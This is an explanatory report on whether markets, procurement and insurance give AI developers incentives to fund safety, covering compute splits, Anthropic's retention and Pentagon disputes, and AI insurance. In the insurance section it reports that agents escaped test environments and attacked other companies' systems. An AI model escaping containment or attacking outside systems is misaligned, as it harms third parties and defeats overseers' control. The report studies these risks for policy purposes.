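Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, since developers also learn from models already in use. The other half comes from dedicated computing power, with diminishing returns. When developers dedicate the usual 5% of their computing power, new knowledge halves the danger at a given level of capability about every eight months. At 20%, they learn one and a half times as fast, so the danger halves about every five and a half months.

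The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the period. If the regulator uses this allowance to keep about 15% of the developer's computing power in safety throughout, the chance falls to about 58%. If the developer instead starts with more than a third in safety and gradually returns to 5%, the chance falls to 51%. Starting high works better because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less when computing power is still scarce and models are weaker. Capability research continues at full speed in both cases.

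Gan then asks what happens if the regulator must fix a constant split before it knows how safety research works. The 13 possible cases differ in how productive safety research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, whether the danger continues after the period ends, and whether safety work also advances capability.

In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capability, committing early raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best constant split a fully informed regulator could choose from the same options. When safety work advances capability, the gap reaches 5.9 points in the main case. Such work brings customers better services sooner, so an informed regulator could justify taking more computing power from them for safety.

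The fall from 75% to 51% depends on the assumed returns to safety research. Gan chose the value 0.086 to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a stricter safety regime would reduce the risk to 40%, and treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start. The same kind of plan would leave a 58% chance of catastrophe if the pause reduced the risk only to 50%, and a 43% chance if the pause reduced it to 30%.

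The small loss from committing early also depends on the cases chosen, and in all of them safety research is of some use. A sturdier part of the argument is that, unless safety work advances capability, the services customers lose under a given split don't depend on how well the research works. The regulator therefore knows in advance which splits keep that loss of services acceptable.

The model is less helpful for deciding whether to spend the money at all. It gives the regulator a fixed allowance and assumes that using it always brings some gain, so learning how productive safety research is rarely changes the regulator's choice. But that knowledge could change whether the allowance is worth spending. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 97.9% to 96.8%.

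Safety research is also a single activity in the model, so the regulator never has to choose between good and bad projects, the choice central to the knowledge explanation. The model's developer has no goals of its own. The model gives a regulator some reason to commit computing power before the science is settled, but it can't show that a company would do so voluntarily.

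## Do buyers ask for safety, and do they pay for it?

A company has more reason to fund safety work voluntarily if its customers will pay for it. Their willingness to pay depends largely on whose safety is at stake. Buyers have an obvious interest in an AI system that doesn't leak their data, make expensive mistakes or get them sued. They have much less interest in protecting strangers from criminals who use the same model, or in keeping future systems under human control.

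Suppose a bank would lose $50 million if its AI assistant leaked client records. If a developer can cut the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.5%, the bank should be willing to pay up to $250,000 a year for that. Suppose the developer can also prevent $1 million a year of expected harm to hospitals by storing every customer's prompts and searching them for signs of cyberattacks. The bank gains almost nothing from this. If the stored prompts add 0.1 percentage points to its own yearly chance of a leak, its expected losses rise by $50,000 a year, so it would rather buy from a developer that stores nothing.

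Strong demand for the first kind of safety can therefore weaken the second. Tsoy's finding that competition raises safety spending applies to the first kind, because the business customers in his model themselves pay for the errors.

### What public buyers require

Governments answer to voters, so they should be more willing than most buyers to pay for the safety of third parties. They also buy a great deal. Tomei and colleagues describe the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion, as the world's largest single customer. Its purchasing standards influence what suppliers build.

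The main rules for US civilian agencies come from two memoranda that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires language models to be truthful and politically neutral.

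The United Kingdom leaves more to each buyer. Its Procurement Act 2023 lets public bodies choose their own criteria for awarding a contract, and its guidance on buying AI is mostly advisory. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, though it is not a procurement law. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The EU has also published optional model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI.

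| Buyer | What a supplier must show or support | Can a product fail on safety? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | For high-impact uses, testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight | Yes, the agency must stop a high-impact use that falls short, unless a senior official grants a waiver | Mostly the agency |
| UK public bodies | Whatever the contract asks for, often including a certificate of basic cybersecurity | Yes, if the buyer makes safety a condition | The buyer, and outside certifiers for cybersecurity |
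| EU public bodies | For high-risk uses, risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight | Yes, a public body may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the required EU register | Mostly the developer, with supervision by national authorities |

These rules protect some people outside the sale, such as a person whom an AI system wrongly denies a benefit. A private buyer might ignore that harm. But none of the rules requires a developer to pass a specified test of resistance to criminal misuse, or of human control over the model, before selling to the government. A model with weak safeguards against helping to build biological weapons could still meet the requirements for an office assistant.

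In cybersecurity, by contrast, buyers already have standards to cite. Tomei and colleagues point to the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which sets three levels of protection and requires verification that suppliers comply. AI developers go through similar checks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic underwent 18 months of vetting to support classified projects. In June 2025 it also received the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified government work. A month later it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

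Companies will evidently go through slow and demanding checks when a large customer requires them. This supports the incentive explanation, but missing knowledge may explain why no similar requirement exists for catastrophic misuse. An official can require a cybersecurity certificate with one line in a contract, but no equivalent certificate exists for resistance to misuse. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that their procurement proposal needs generally applicable measures of AI safety and reliability.

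### What private buyers pay for

Tomei and colleagues argue that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to business adoption of AI, so a developer that reduces this uncertainty should sell more. Here they mostly mean risks to the business itself. Managers in surveys name security or reliability as a reason for choosing a supplier, but this is also weak evidence of how much they would pay, because they don't have to spend anything to name a reason.

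Experiments on online privacy offer better evidence, although they don't concern AI models. In 2011, Janice Tsai and colleagues reported that shoppers paid about 60 cents more on purchases of about $15, a premium of roughly 4%, to buy from websites that better protected their privacy. They were paying for their own safety, and did so only when they could easily see how well each site protected privacy.

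In 2017, Susan Athey and colleagues tested something closer to an externality. They asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students free pizza in return. The offer made students less likely to give false addresses to protect their friends, even among those who said they cared about privacy. The stakes were much lower than in a cyberattack, but the experiment shows that a small reward can lead people to give up someone else's protection.

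In its registration statement, Anthropic suggests to investors that its emphasis on safety may attract businesses, and warns that a lapse could drive customers away. Both claims are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of the effect. Customers are also most likely to leave over a lapse they notice, such as a data leak.

The company's rapid growth doesn't settle the matter either. A clean test would compare two models that differ only in safety, but the leading models also differ in price and abilities. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that can block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, according to Forrester's analyst note for buyers, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions. Customers who accepted this may have valued the safeguards, or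 they may have wanted the best model and put up with them.

### Customers resist a safeguard

Fable 5 also came with a safety measure that was harder for customers to ignore. Some businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that from June 9 the company would keep both for 30 days when customers used Fable 5 or models of similar ability. The new terms overrode the earlier agreements, as Forrester warned buyers.

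The terms were a safety measure, mainly for the benefit of outsiders. Anthropic explained that some attacks, such as trying hundreds of wordings of a forbidden question, become visible only across many requests. Suppose 2% of an ordinary user's requests look mildly suspicious, and 10% of an attacker's do. A single suspicious request is weak evidence of an attack. But in 200 requests, the ordinary user would send about four suspicious ones and the attacker about 20. A monitoring system could detect that difference, but only if somebody has kept the requests.

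Anthropic limited the loss of privacy. Its employees could read a conversation only if a system had flagged it for possible serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A log that reviewers could not alter recorded each reading.

Some large customers still objected. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), published one day after the launch and based on a report by The Verge, attributes Microsoft's decision to the retention terms. Microsoft continued to offer Fable 5 to its own business customers, according to The Free Press Journal, so it apparently objected to the storage of its own data and not to the model as a product.

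Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models with data retention. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its clients and change its contracts. Rules may also restrict who can read legal papers or drug safety reports.

Competition added to the pressure. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, notes that in August OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring misuse without retaining customers' prompts and answers. In September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic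 charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

More than 100 customers helped develop the system, including several of the largest US banks. This is evidence that businesses don't simply reject safety measures. The customers mostly objected to Anthropic holding the data and reading flagged conversations, and many wanted better monitoring of their own AI agents. Their pressure may have led to a design that keeps much of the protection but burdens buyers less.

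However, Anthropic relaxed the old measure before the new one was ready. From September 1, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. The new measure, which let customers store the data on their own servers, was available by November 23 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). For up to 12 weeks, some customers used the models without a safeguard that Anthropic had described as necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. The company may have judged that these customers were unlikely to be attackers, but attackers can steal a trusted customer's login details.

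The replacement may also be weaker against some threats. If a customer's employee misuses the model, the customer decides how to respond to the warning and may prefer to keep the matter quiet. If criminals spread an attack across stolen accounts at several companies, the pattern may be harder to see when each company holds its own records.

Nobody has published a figure for the sales lost because of the original terms. Mowshowitz lists the retention problem, disappointing models and a strong model from OpenAI among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker position in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% from the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion. If the terms had reduced that revenue by 2% (an invented figure), the loss would have been about $340 million, roughly two-thirds of the earlier illustration's figure for Anthropic's safety spending in all of 2025, narrowly defined.

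### The Pentagon penalises a restriction

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved a different kind of safety measure, a limit on what a customer may do with a model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed many activities that Anthropic prohibits for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but they did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

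In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

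Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the term. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to deal with sabotage by adversaries.

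Anthropic risked losing much more than the contract. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year, which is roughly 0.2% of the company's annual revenue at the rate of the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic feared that a lasting ban would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

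The courts disagreed about the government's reasons. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It noted that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without treating them as a security risk, and that private negotiations continued after the designation. It also found that the government had not shown it would have punished Anthropic for its contract position alone. If the court is right, the punishment is stronger evidence that companies face risks for criticising this government than for insisting on safety restrictions.

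A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks. On this reading, Anthropic's commitment to its principles was a reason to distrust its product. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and he expects the full court to grant it.

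The "any lawful use" term is clearer evidence about demand than the designation, because it applies to every AI supplier, whether or not it has criticised the government. A supplier can lose a Pentagon contract by insisting on more safety restrictions than the law requires, and a less restrictive rival can win it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, although the two companies disagreed about how much protection the agreement contained.

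The Pentagon does care about other kinds of safety. It runs its own security tests on each new Claude model and evaluates the model's behaviour before approving it for operations. It wants a dependable product but also wants to decide how to use it.

There is a reasonable argument for this position. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander may not be able to stop and ask a company for permission. Elected governments also have a better claim than a private company to decide what the military may do. But this argument relies on the law to protect outsiders, and Amodei objected that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology.

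Consumers seem to have reacted differently. In the days after the dispute became public, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Many people evidently liked the company's stand, or at least heard of Claude because of it. Since the app is free to download, its rise shows that a public stand can attract customers but not how much they would pay for a company to take one.

Anthropic now warns investors in its registration statement that its approach to safety carries commercial risks, including possible "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A reputation for safety can therefore win some customers and lose others. The model of a company's choice has no term for the lost customers. Losing them could make a company do less for safety even if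 it bore all of the expected harm.

### Governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues think that buyers and investors could reward safety much more strongly if they had better information. They propose four ways to make risk affect a company's finances: insurance, outside audits, procurement standards, and due diligence (the checks investors make before investing). The standard disclosures they favour, on matters such as incidents and error rates, would support all four.

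They describe the value of an AI project to a buyer with a simple formula:

risk-adjusted value = E − λ·σ

E is the buyer's expected profit, σ is the standard deviation of that profit (a measure of its uncertainty), and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose an ordinary model brings an expected profit of $10 million with a standard deviation of $4 million. A safer model costs $0.5 million more, which lowers the expected profit to $9.5 million, but it halves the standard deviation to $2 million. A buyer with a λ of 0.3 values the ordinary model at $8.8 million and the safer one at $8.9 million, so it chooses the safer one.

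Missing information can change this choice. Tomei and colleagues suppose that a buyer or investor who knows less than the developer may act as if λ were higher or lower than it really is:

λ = λ₀·exp(a·I)

Here λ₀ is the buyer's attitude when it has full information, I is the size of the information gap, and a shows whether the gap makes the buyer more or less cautious. If λ₀ is 0.3, I is 1 and a is −0.5, the buyer acts as if λ were about 0.18. It values the ordinary model at about $9.3 million and the safer one at about $9.1 million, so it buys the ordinary one. Disclosure would correct this mistake. But if a is +0.5, the gap makes the buyer overcautious, and disclosure would reduce its demand for safety.

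The formula covers only the buyer's own profits. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E leaves out harm to others unless somebody deliberately includes it. They also say they are not claiming that market forces alone can adequately protect society.

Most of their case studies also concern risks to a company's own users or staff. Weak encryption at Zoom, the video-call company, mainly put its own users at risk. After users and investors became worried about it, Zoom hired outside firms to test its security and then improved its product. NASA set strict reliability standards for suppliers to the Apollo programme, whose failures could have killed NASA's astronauts.

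The 2010 oil spill from BP's Deepwater Horizon rig did harm outsiders. Tomei and colleagues report that BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements and lost 55% of its market value. They credit pressure from investors with later improvements in safety and governance. But the investors acted after the disaster, and they had a strong reason to care because the law made BP pay for so much of the harm. The case suggests that investors can pass on pressure from legal liability, but it gives less reason to think they would create such pressure themselves.

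Procurement is the most promising of these tools for protecting outsiders, because a government can decide to pay for benefits to the public. It could, for example, buy only models that cost attackers at least $10,000 to jailbreak. FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models suggests that outside testers could already check such a requirement, at least roughly. Tomei and colleagues warn that strict standards can keep small suppliers out of the market, since compliance is expensive.

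The size of the purchase also matters. If stronger safeguards would cost a developer $300 million a year and bring it no other benefit, it would not add them to keep a contract worth $100 million. Several governments could make the safeguards worthwhile if they adopted the same requirement and together offered enough profitable business to cover the cost. But any one of them could undermine the arrangement by buying the cheaper model.

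## What insurers cover, refuse and charge for

Insurers have a more direct interest in AI safety than most buyers because they pay for accidents with their own money. An insurer loses customers to cheaper rivals if it overestimates a risk, and loses money on claims if it underestimates one. Insurers' refusals and prices are therefore useful evidence about whether knowledge or incentives are missing. Knowledge is missing if insurers refuse to cover AI because they can't estimate the losses, while incentives are missing if insurers would cover it but few developers want to pay. Insurers may also understand a risk fairly well but be unable to survive paying for it.

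### How an insurer sets a price

Insurers base premiums on the expected loss. Suppose an insurer would pay a business $10 million if its AI agent made a serious error, and many years of records show that 1% of similar businesses have such an error each year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer adds 25% for expenses and profit and charges $125,000.

A second insurer has no such records. Its best guess is also 1%, but it can't rule out 2%, so it charges $250,000, twice what it would charge if it were sure of the 1%. This caution is sensible because customers pick the lowest quote, which tends to come from whichever insurer has underestimated the risk most. Economists call this the winner's curse.

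The second insurer could also set a limit, the most it will pay. With a limit of $2 million it would charge only $50,000, but the customer would have to cover the part of any loss above $2 million. Or it could write an exclusion, a clause that removes a type of loss from the policy.

A customer that could prove its true rate was 1% would save $125,000 a year, so it would have a good reason to pay for an audit. Insurance can therefore create demand for better measurement.

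Better measurement helps insurers much less when losses are correlated, meaning they hit many policyholders at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the businesses rely on the same AI model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The expected loss is still $10,000 per customer, but the insurer now needs nearly $10 billion in reserve. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each customer must pay about $80,000 more. Few customers would pay that, and knowing the 1% exactly would not lower the price.

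Tomei and colleagues see this danger in the many industries that now build on a few shared models. They suggest catastrophe bonds could help. Investors who buy these bonds lose money if a specified disaster happens, which spreads the risk across global capital markets. But the event that triggers payment may not match the losses policyholders suffer.

Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. In the model of a company's choice, a company that bears 30% of the harm spends $0.8 billion on safety. If it could insure that whole share for a fixed premium, it would spend nothing, because safety work would no longer save it money. If the insurer could observe the safety work and cut the premium to match, the company would spend $0.8 billion again. Voluntary insurance is therefore unlikely to improve on the incentive that liability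 already provides. Compulsory insurance can do more if it covers harm too large for the company to pay for on its own.

### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Most US businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain wrongs such as libel. These policies used to make no mention of AI, so they covered AI losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI". This began to change in January 2026, when Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

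*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of three of the exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

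The words "arising out of" might let an insurer refuse a whole claim when AI played only a small part in the job. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate, which then contributes to a later accident.

W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, which are among the largest insurers, had all filed by April to use the ISO exclusion forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, searched state records up to the end of July and found 4,078 filings of such exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

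These figures count regulatory filings, so they don't show how many policies are affected. An insurer that files the same form in every state adds about 50 to the total, but may then attach the form to thousands of policies or to none. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that insurers were still deciding what to do. How widely they use the forms will become clearer only as businesses renew their policies. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a divided market in which most insurers still had no wording on AI.

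Exclusions could strengthen demand for safe products, since a business that must pay for its AI system's mistakes has more reason to choose a reliable one. But a small firm may go bankrupt after a serious accident and leave the victims unpaid. It may also decide not to use AI, which is Allen's (2026) main worry in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

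### Policies that cover AI, and the tests they require

Other insurers sell AI cover deliberately. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. Munich Re's own specialists examine the system before it is covered. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a similar product through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Armilla assesses the system's performance at the start, and the policy pays if performance later falls well below that level.

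The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires customers seeking cover for AI agents to pass an audit against its standard, AIUC-1, which includes repeated tests by people trying to make the agent fail. These specialist insurers offer limits in the tens of millions of dollars, which is enough for many business disputes but far less than the disasters discussed earlier would cost.

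These policies give limited support to the knowledge explanation, because insurers have offered cover where someone can test for the failure. If a chatbot answers thousands of questions a day, an insurer can learn its error rate within weeks, but nobody can learn this way how often frontier models cause catastrophes.

There seems to be no reliable public total for how much AI cover businesses buy. Trades Coverage found no "admitted" product to replace what the new exclusions remove. An admitted insurer holds a state licence and usually files its prices and policy wording with the state. The state also guarantees some claims if the insurer fails. Specialists can sell cover outside that system, so the gap is smaller than the lack of an admitted product suggests, but a small contractor may struggle to find or afford such a policy.

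### What frontier developers hold

OpenAI hired Aon, a large insurance broker, to help it find insurance. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with the policy, though one source put the figure much lower. The sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential cost of several multibillion-dollar lawsuits. These figures date from 2025, and OpenAI may have bought more cover since.

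Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The economics publication EconoFact says Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own money, and that other AI companies have considered setting aside investors' funds for the same purpose.

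Anthropic warns in its registration statement that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It adds that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The filing's warnings don't show how large the gap in coverage is. The filing also mentions rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays claims against a company's leaders. Those costs are poor evidence of AI risk because any company that sells shares to the public can expect to pay more for this insurance.

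A company as large as Anthropic can pay for moderate losses itself. Anthropic's copyright settlement was less than a tenth of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Such a company needs insurance mainly for losses so large that insurers won't cover them. As a result, no insurer has enough at stake to inspect a frontier developer closely for the risks that worry the public most.

### Why insurers refuse

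Lyons says insurers are adding the new exclusions because AI losses can accumulate very quickly and because insurers have little loss history on which to base prices. For example, a badly adjusted AI inspection system could approve an entire run of faulty goods before anyone noticed, and that one error could lead to thousands of claims.

| Risk | What insurers offer | Main reason for refusing | What this suggests |
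|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday business use of generative AI | Cover under policies that don't exclude it | Little loss history, and errors that repeat across many claims | Missing knowledge and correlated losses |
| Poor performance by a system they have tested | Specialist policies with modest limits | Usually none below the limit | Measurement makes cover possible |
| Very large lawsuits against developers | Cover for part of the cost | Too little capacity | Losses too large or too correlated |
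| A catastrophe caused by a frontier model | Little or nothing | Too little capacity and expertise | Both of these, and perhaps weak demand |

Missing data should become less of an obstacle for everyday uses as claims accumulate. There have been few so far: in October, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insurers are therefore excluding AI because they fear losses, not because they have already had large ones. Doyle wanted them to avoid broad exclusions, though as a broker he earns money when they provide cover. A colleague of his argued that AI often just causes familiar kinds of accidents in a new way, and that insurers would find it impossible to separate AI's part from the rest.

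For the developers themselves, correlated losses look like the bigger problem. Aon's head of cyber risk said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Better safety tests would help only if they convinced insurers that such a mistake was extremely unlikely.

None of these insurers or brokers blames the limited supply of cover on a shortage of willing customers. OpenAI's search for cover suggests that developers want protection against lawsuits they would otherwise pay for themselves. But a company has little reason to insure against losses greater than its own worth, because it couldn't pay the excess anyway and the benefit of the extra cover would go to the victims. Demand for catastrophe cover could therefore be weak, but insurers don't offer enough of it to test this.

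### When insurance makes an industry safer

Trout argues that buying insurance reduces harm, despite moral hazard, when two conditions hold. Something must be distorting the company's choices, because insurers can't improve on a company that already takes the right amount of care. The insurer's efforts to prevent losses must also outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages.

Insurers can encourage safety by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, charging riskier ones more, and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. They sometimes also fund research or lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers, for example, jointly pay for an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. A few large insurers can organise this far more easily than millions of drivers could.

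Trout expects the benefit to depend on who gets hurt and how badly. He sorts accidents into four groups, with examples from AI:

| | The victim is a customer | The victim is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows faulty advice and suffers minor harm | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted material |
| Rare, and costing over $100 million | An AI coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major platform | A model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

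Customers can punish a company for frequent failures that hurt them, so insurers have little to add in those cases. Insurers can add most in the bottom right corner, where the victims aren't customers and the company has no past accidents to learn from. The example there no longer sounds far-fetched, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems, though with much less damage than Trout imagines.

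Trout finds several distortions in the frontier AI industry. Earlier sections described the race for market share, the research that rivals can copy, and the shared reputation that one careless company can ruin. Trout also points to psychological causes. AI companies are young, and their founders tend to be optimistic and overconfident. People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so a disaster that has never happened is easy to ignore. Insurers' staff should be less prone to this because they think about rare losses for a living.

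Whether insurers would realise this potential depends on the kind of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete. Trout acknowledges that insurers have often failed, some by underpricing risks to win business and others by encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information. He does not expect a good arrangement to arise by itself, so he wants the law to require AI developers to buy cover.

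His preferred law would apply only to a few major developers, and only to catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover all of these developers. A single insurer would not risk losing customers to a more lenient rival, and it could spread the cost of research across the industry. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they would leave the risk with that company. He thinks the plan would work best if the law also made a specific party pay for an accident without victims having to prove fault, which would give lawyers less room to contest liability.

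Trout rejects a broad requirement for AI companies to insure routine risks with any insurer they choose, because it would add the most paperwork where pressure from customers and existing liability already works fairly well.

Some evidence supports compulsory cover. Trout cites a study of Texas oil and gas drillers by the economist Judson Boomhower. After the state made drillers post bonds to pay for cleanup if they went bankrupt, some small producers left the industry and environmental damage fell. But the state could see what an abandoned well costs to clean up, and nobody has comparable figures for an AI disaster.

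For the largest disasters, premiums alone would do little to raise safety spending. The company in the worked example could pay for $150 billion of a $500 billion disaster. If the law made it buy another $20 billion of cover, roughly the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide, and the premium fell as the company became safer, its safety spending would rise from $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, still only a third of the right amount. The proposal therefore depends heavily on what the insurer does besides setting the premium.

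In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and a colleague (2026) describe a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for research. They argue that lawsuits can't do this well, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements instead of expert investigations. This seems the most convincing part of the case for insurance, because an inspector with the power to withdraw compulsory cover could be useful even if nobody could calculate the right premium.

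But a mutual's members decide how strict it is, and developers in a race might agree on standards that are easy to meet. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from a law requiring developers to buy insurance, although it did not fund his paper. The paper relies mostly on economic theory and does not estimate how much harm the plan would prevent.

### Cyber insurance

Insurers often compare AI with hacking and data theft. Lyons recalls that about twenty years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses that nobody had priced. They wrote exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. Insurers are now excluding AI risks faster than they are offering separate cover for them. Separate cyber cover was already on sale when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard policies, but the AI exclusions came before most contractors could replace the cover they lost.

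The first cyber insurance policies appeared in the late 1990s, when insurers had very little data. A California law in force from 2003 required companies to tell people when someone stole their personal data, and by 2018 every US state had a similar law. These laws made thefts expensive, because companies had to notify and often compensate their customers, so more companies wanted insurance. The laws didn't require companies to buy it, but they did force them to disclose many losses for the first time, which gave insurers information they needed.

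Insurers had two decades of data on cyber risk, but ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, spread so quickly around 2020 that past claims no longer predicted future losses well. US cyber insurance prices more than doubled in 2021. Many insurers began to require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. Customers could have bought this protection years earlier, but many treated it as urgent only when they risked losing cover.

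Tomei and colleagues credit cyber insurance with more accurate pricing and stronger defences, but sceptics point out that insurers took a long time to demand even simple precautions. The ransomware episode fits both views, since insurers acted forcefully once they were losing money. Even with better data, insurers refused to cover some correlated losses. In 2023, Lloyd's began requiring its insurers to exclude major government-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, because one such attack could hit thousands of customers.

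### Nuclear liability

American insurers offered to cover nuclear plants before they had any loss history. In 1957, before the first full-scale commercial plant began operating, a government study estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would not accept a risk of that size, but they formed pools, in which many companies each take a small share of a risk, and offered $60 million of cover per plant, less than 1% of the study's worst case.

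Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators of large reactors to buy all the private cover available. The government promised another $500 million of cover, and the Act capped total liability at the combined amount. Private insurers set their premiums largely by judgement, and their engineers inspected the plants. A detailed official estimate of how often reactors might melt down did not appear until 1975.

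In this case, insurance clearly became compulsory before insurers had measured the risk. They could take part without knowing the probability of an accident accurately, because the pools and the low limit ensured that no single accident could ruin them. This weakens the claim that AI insurance must wait for better data.

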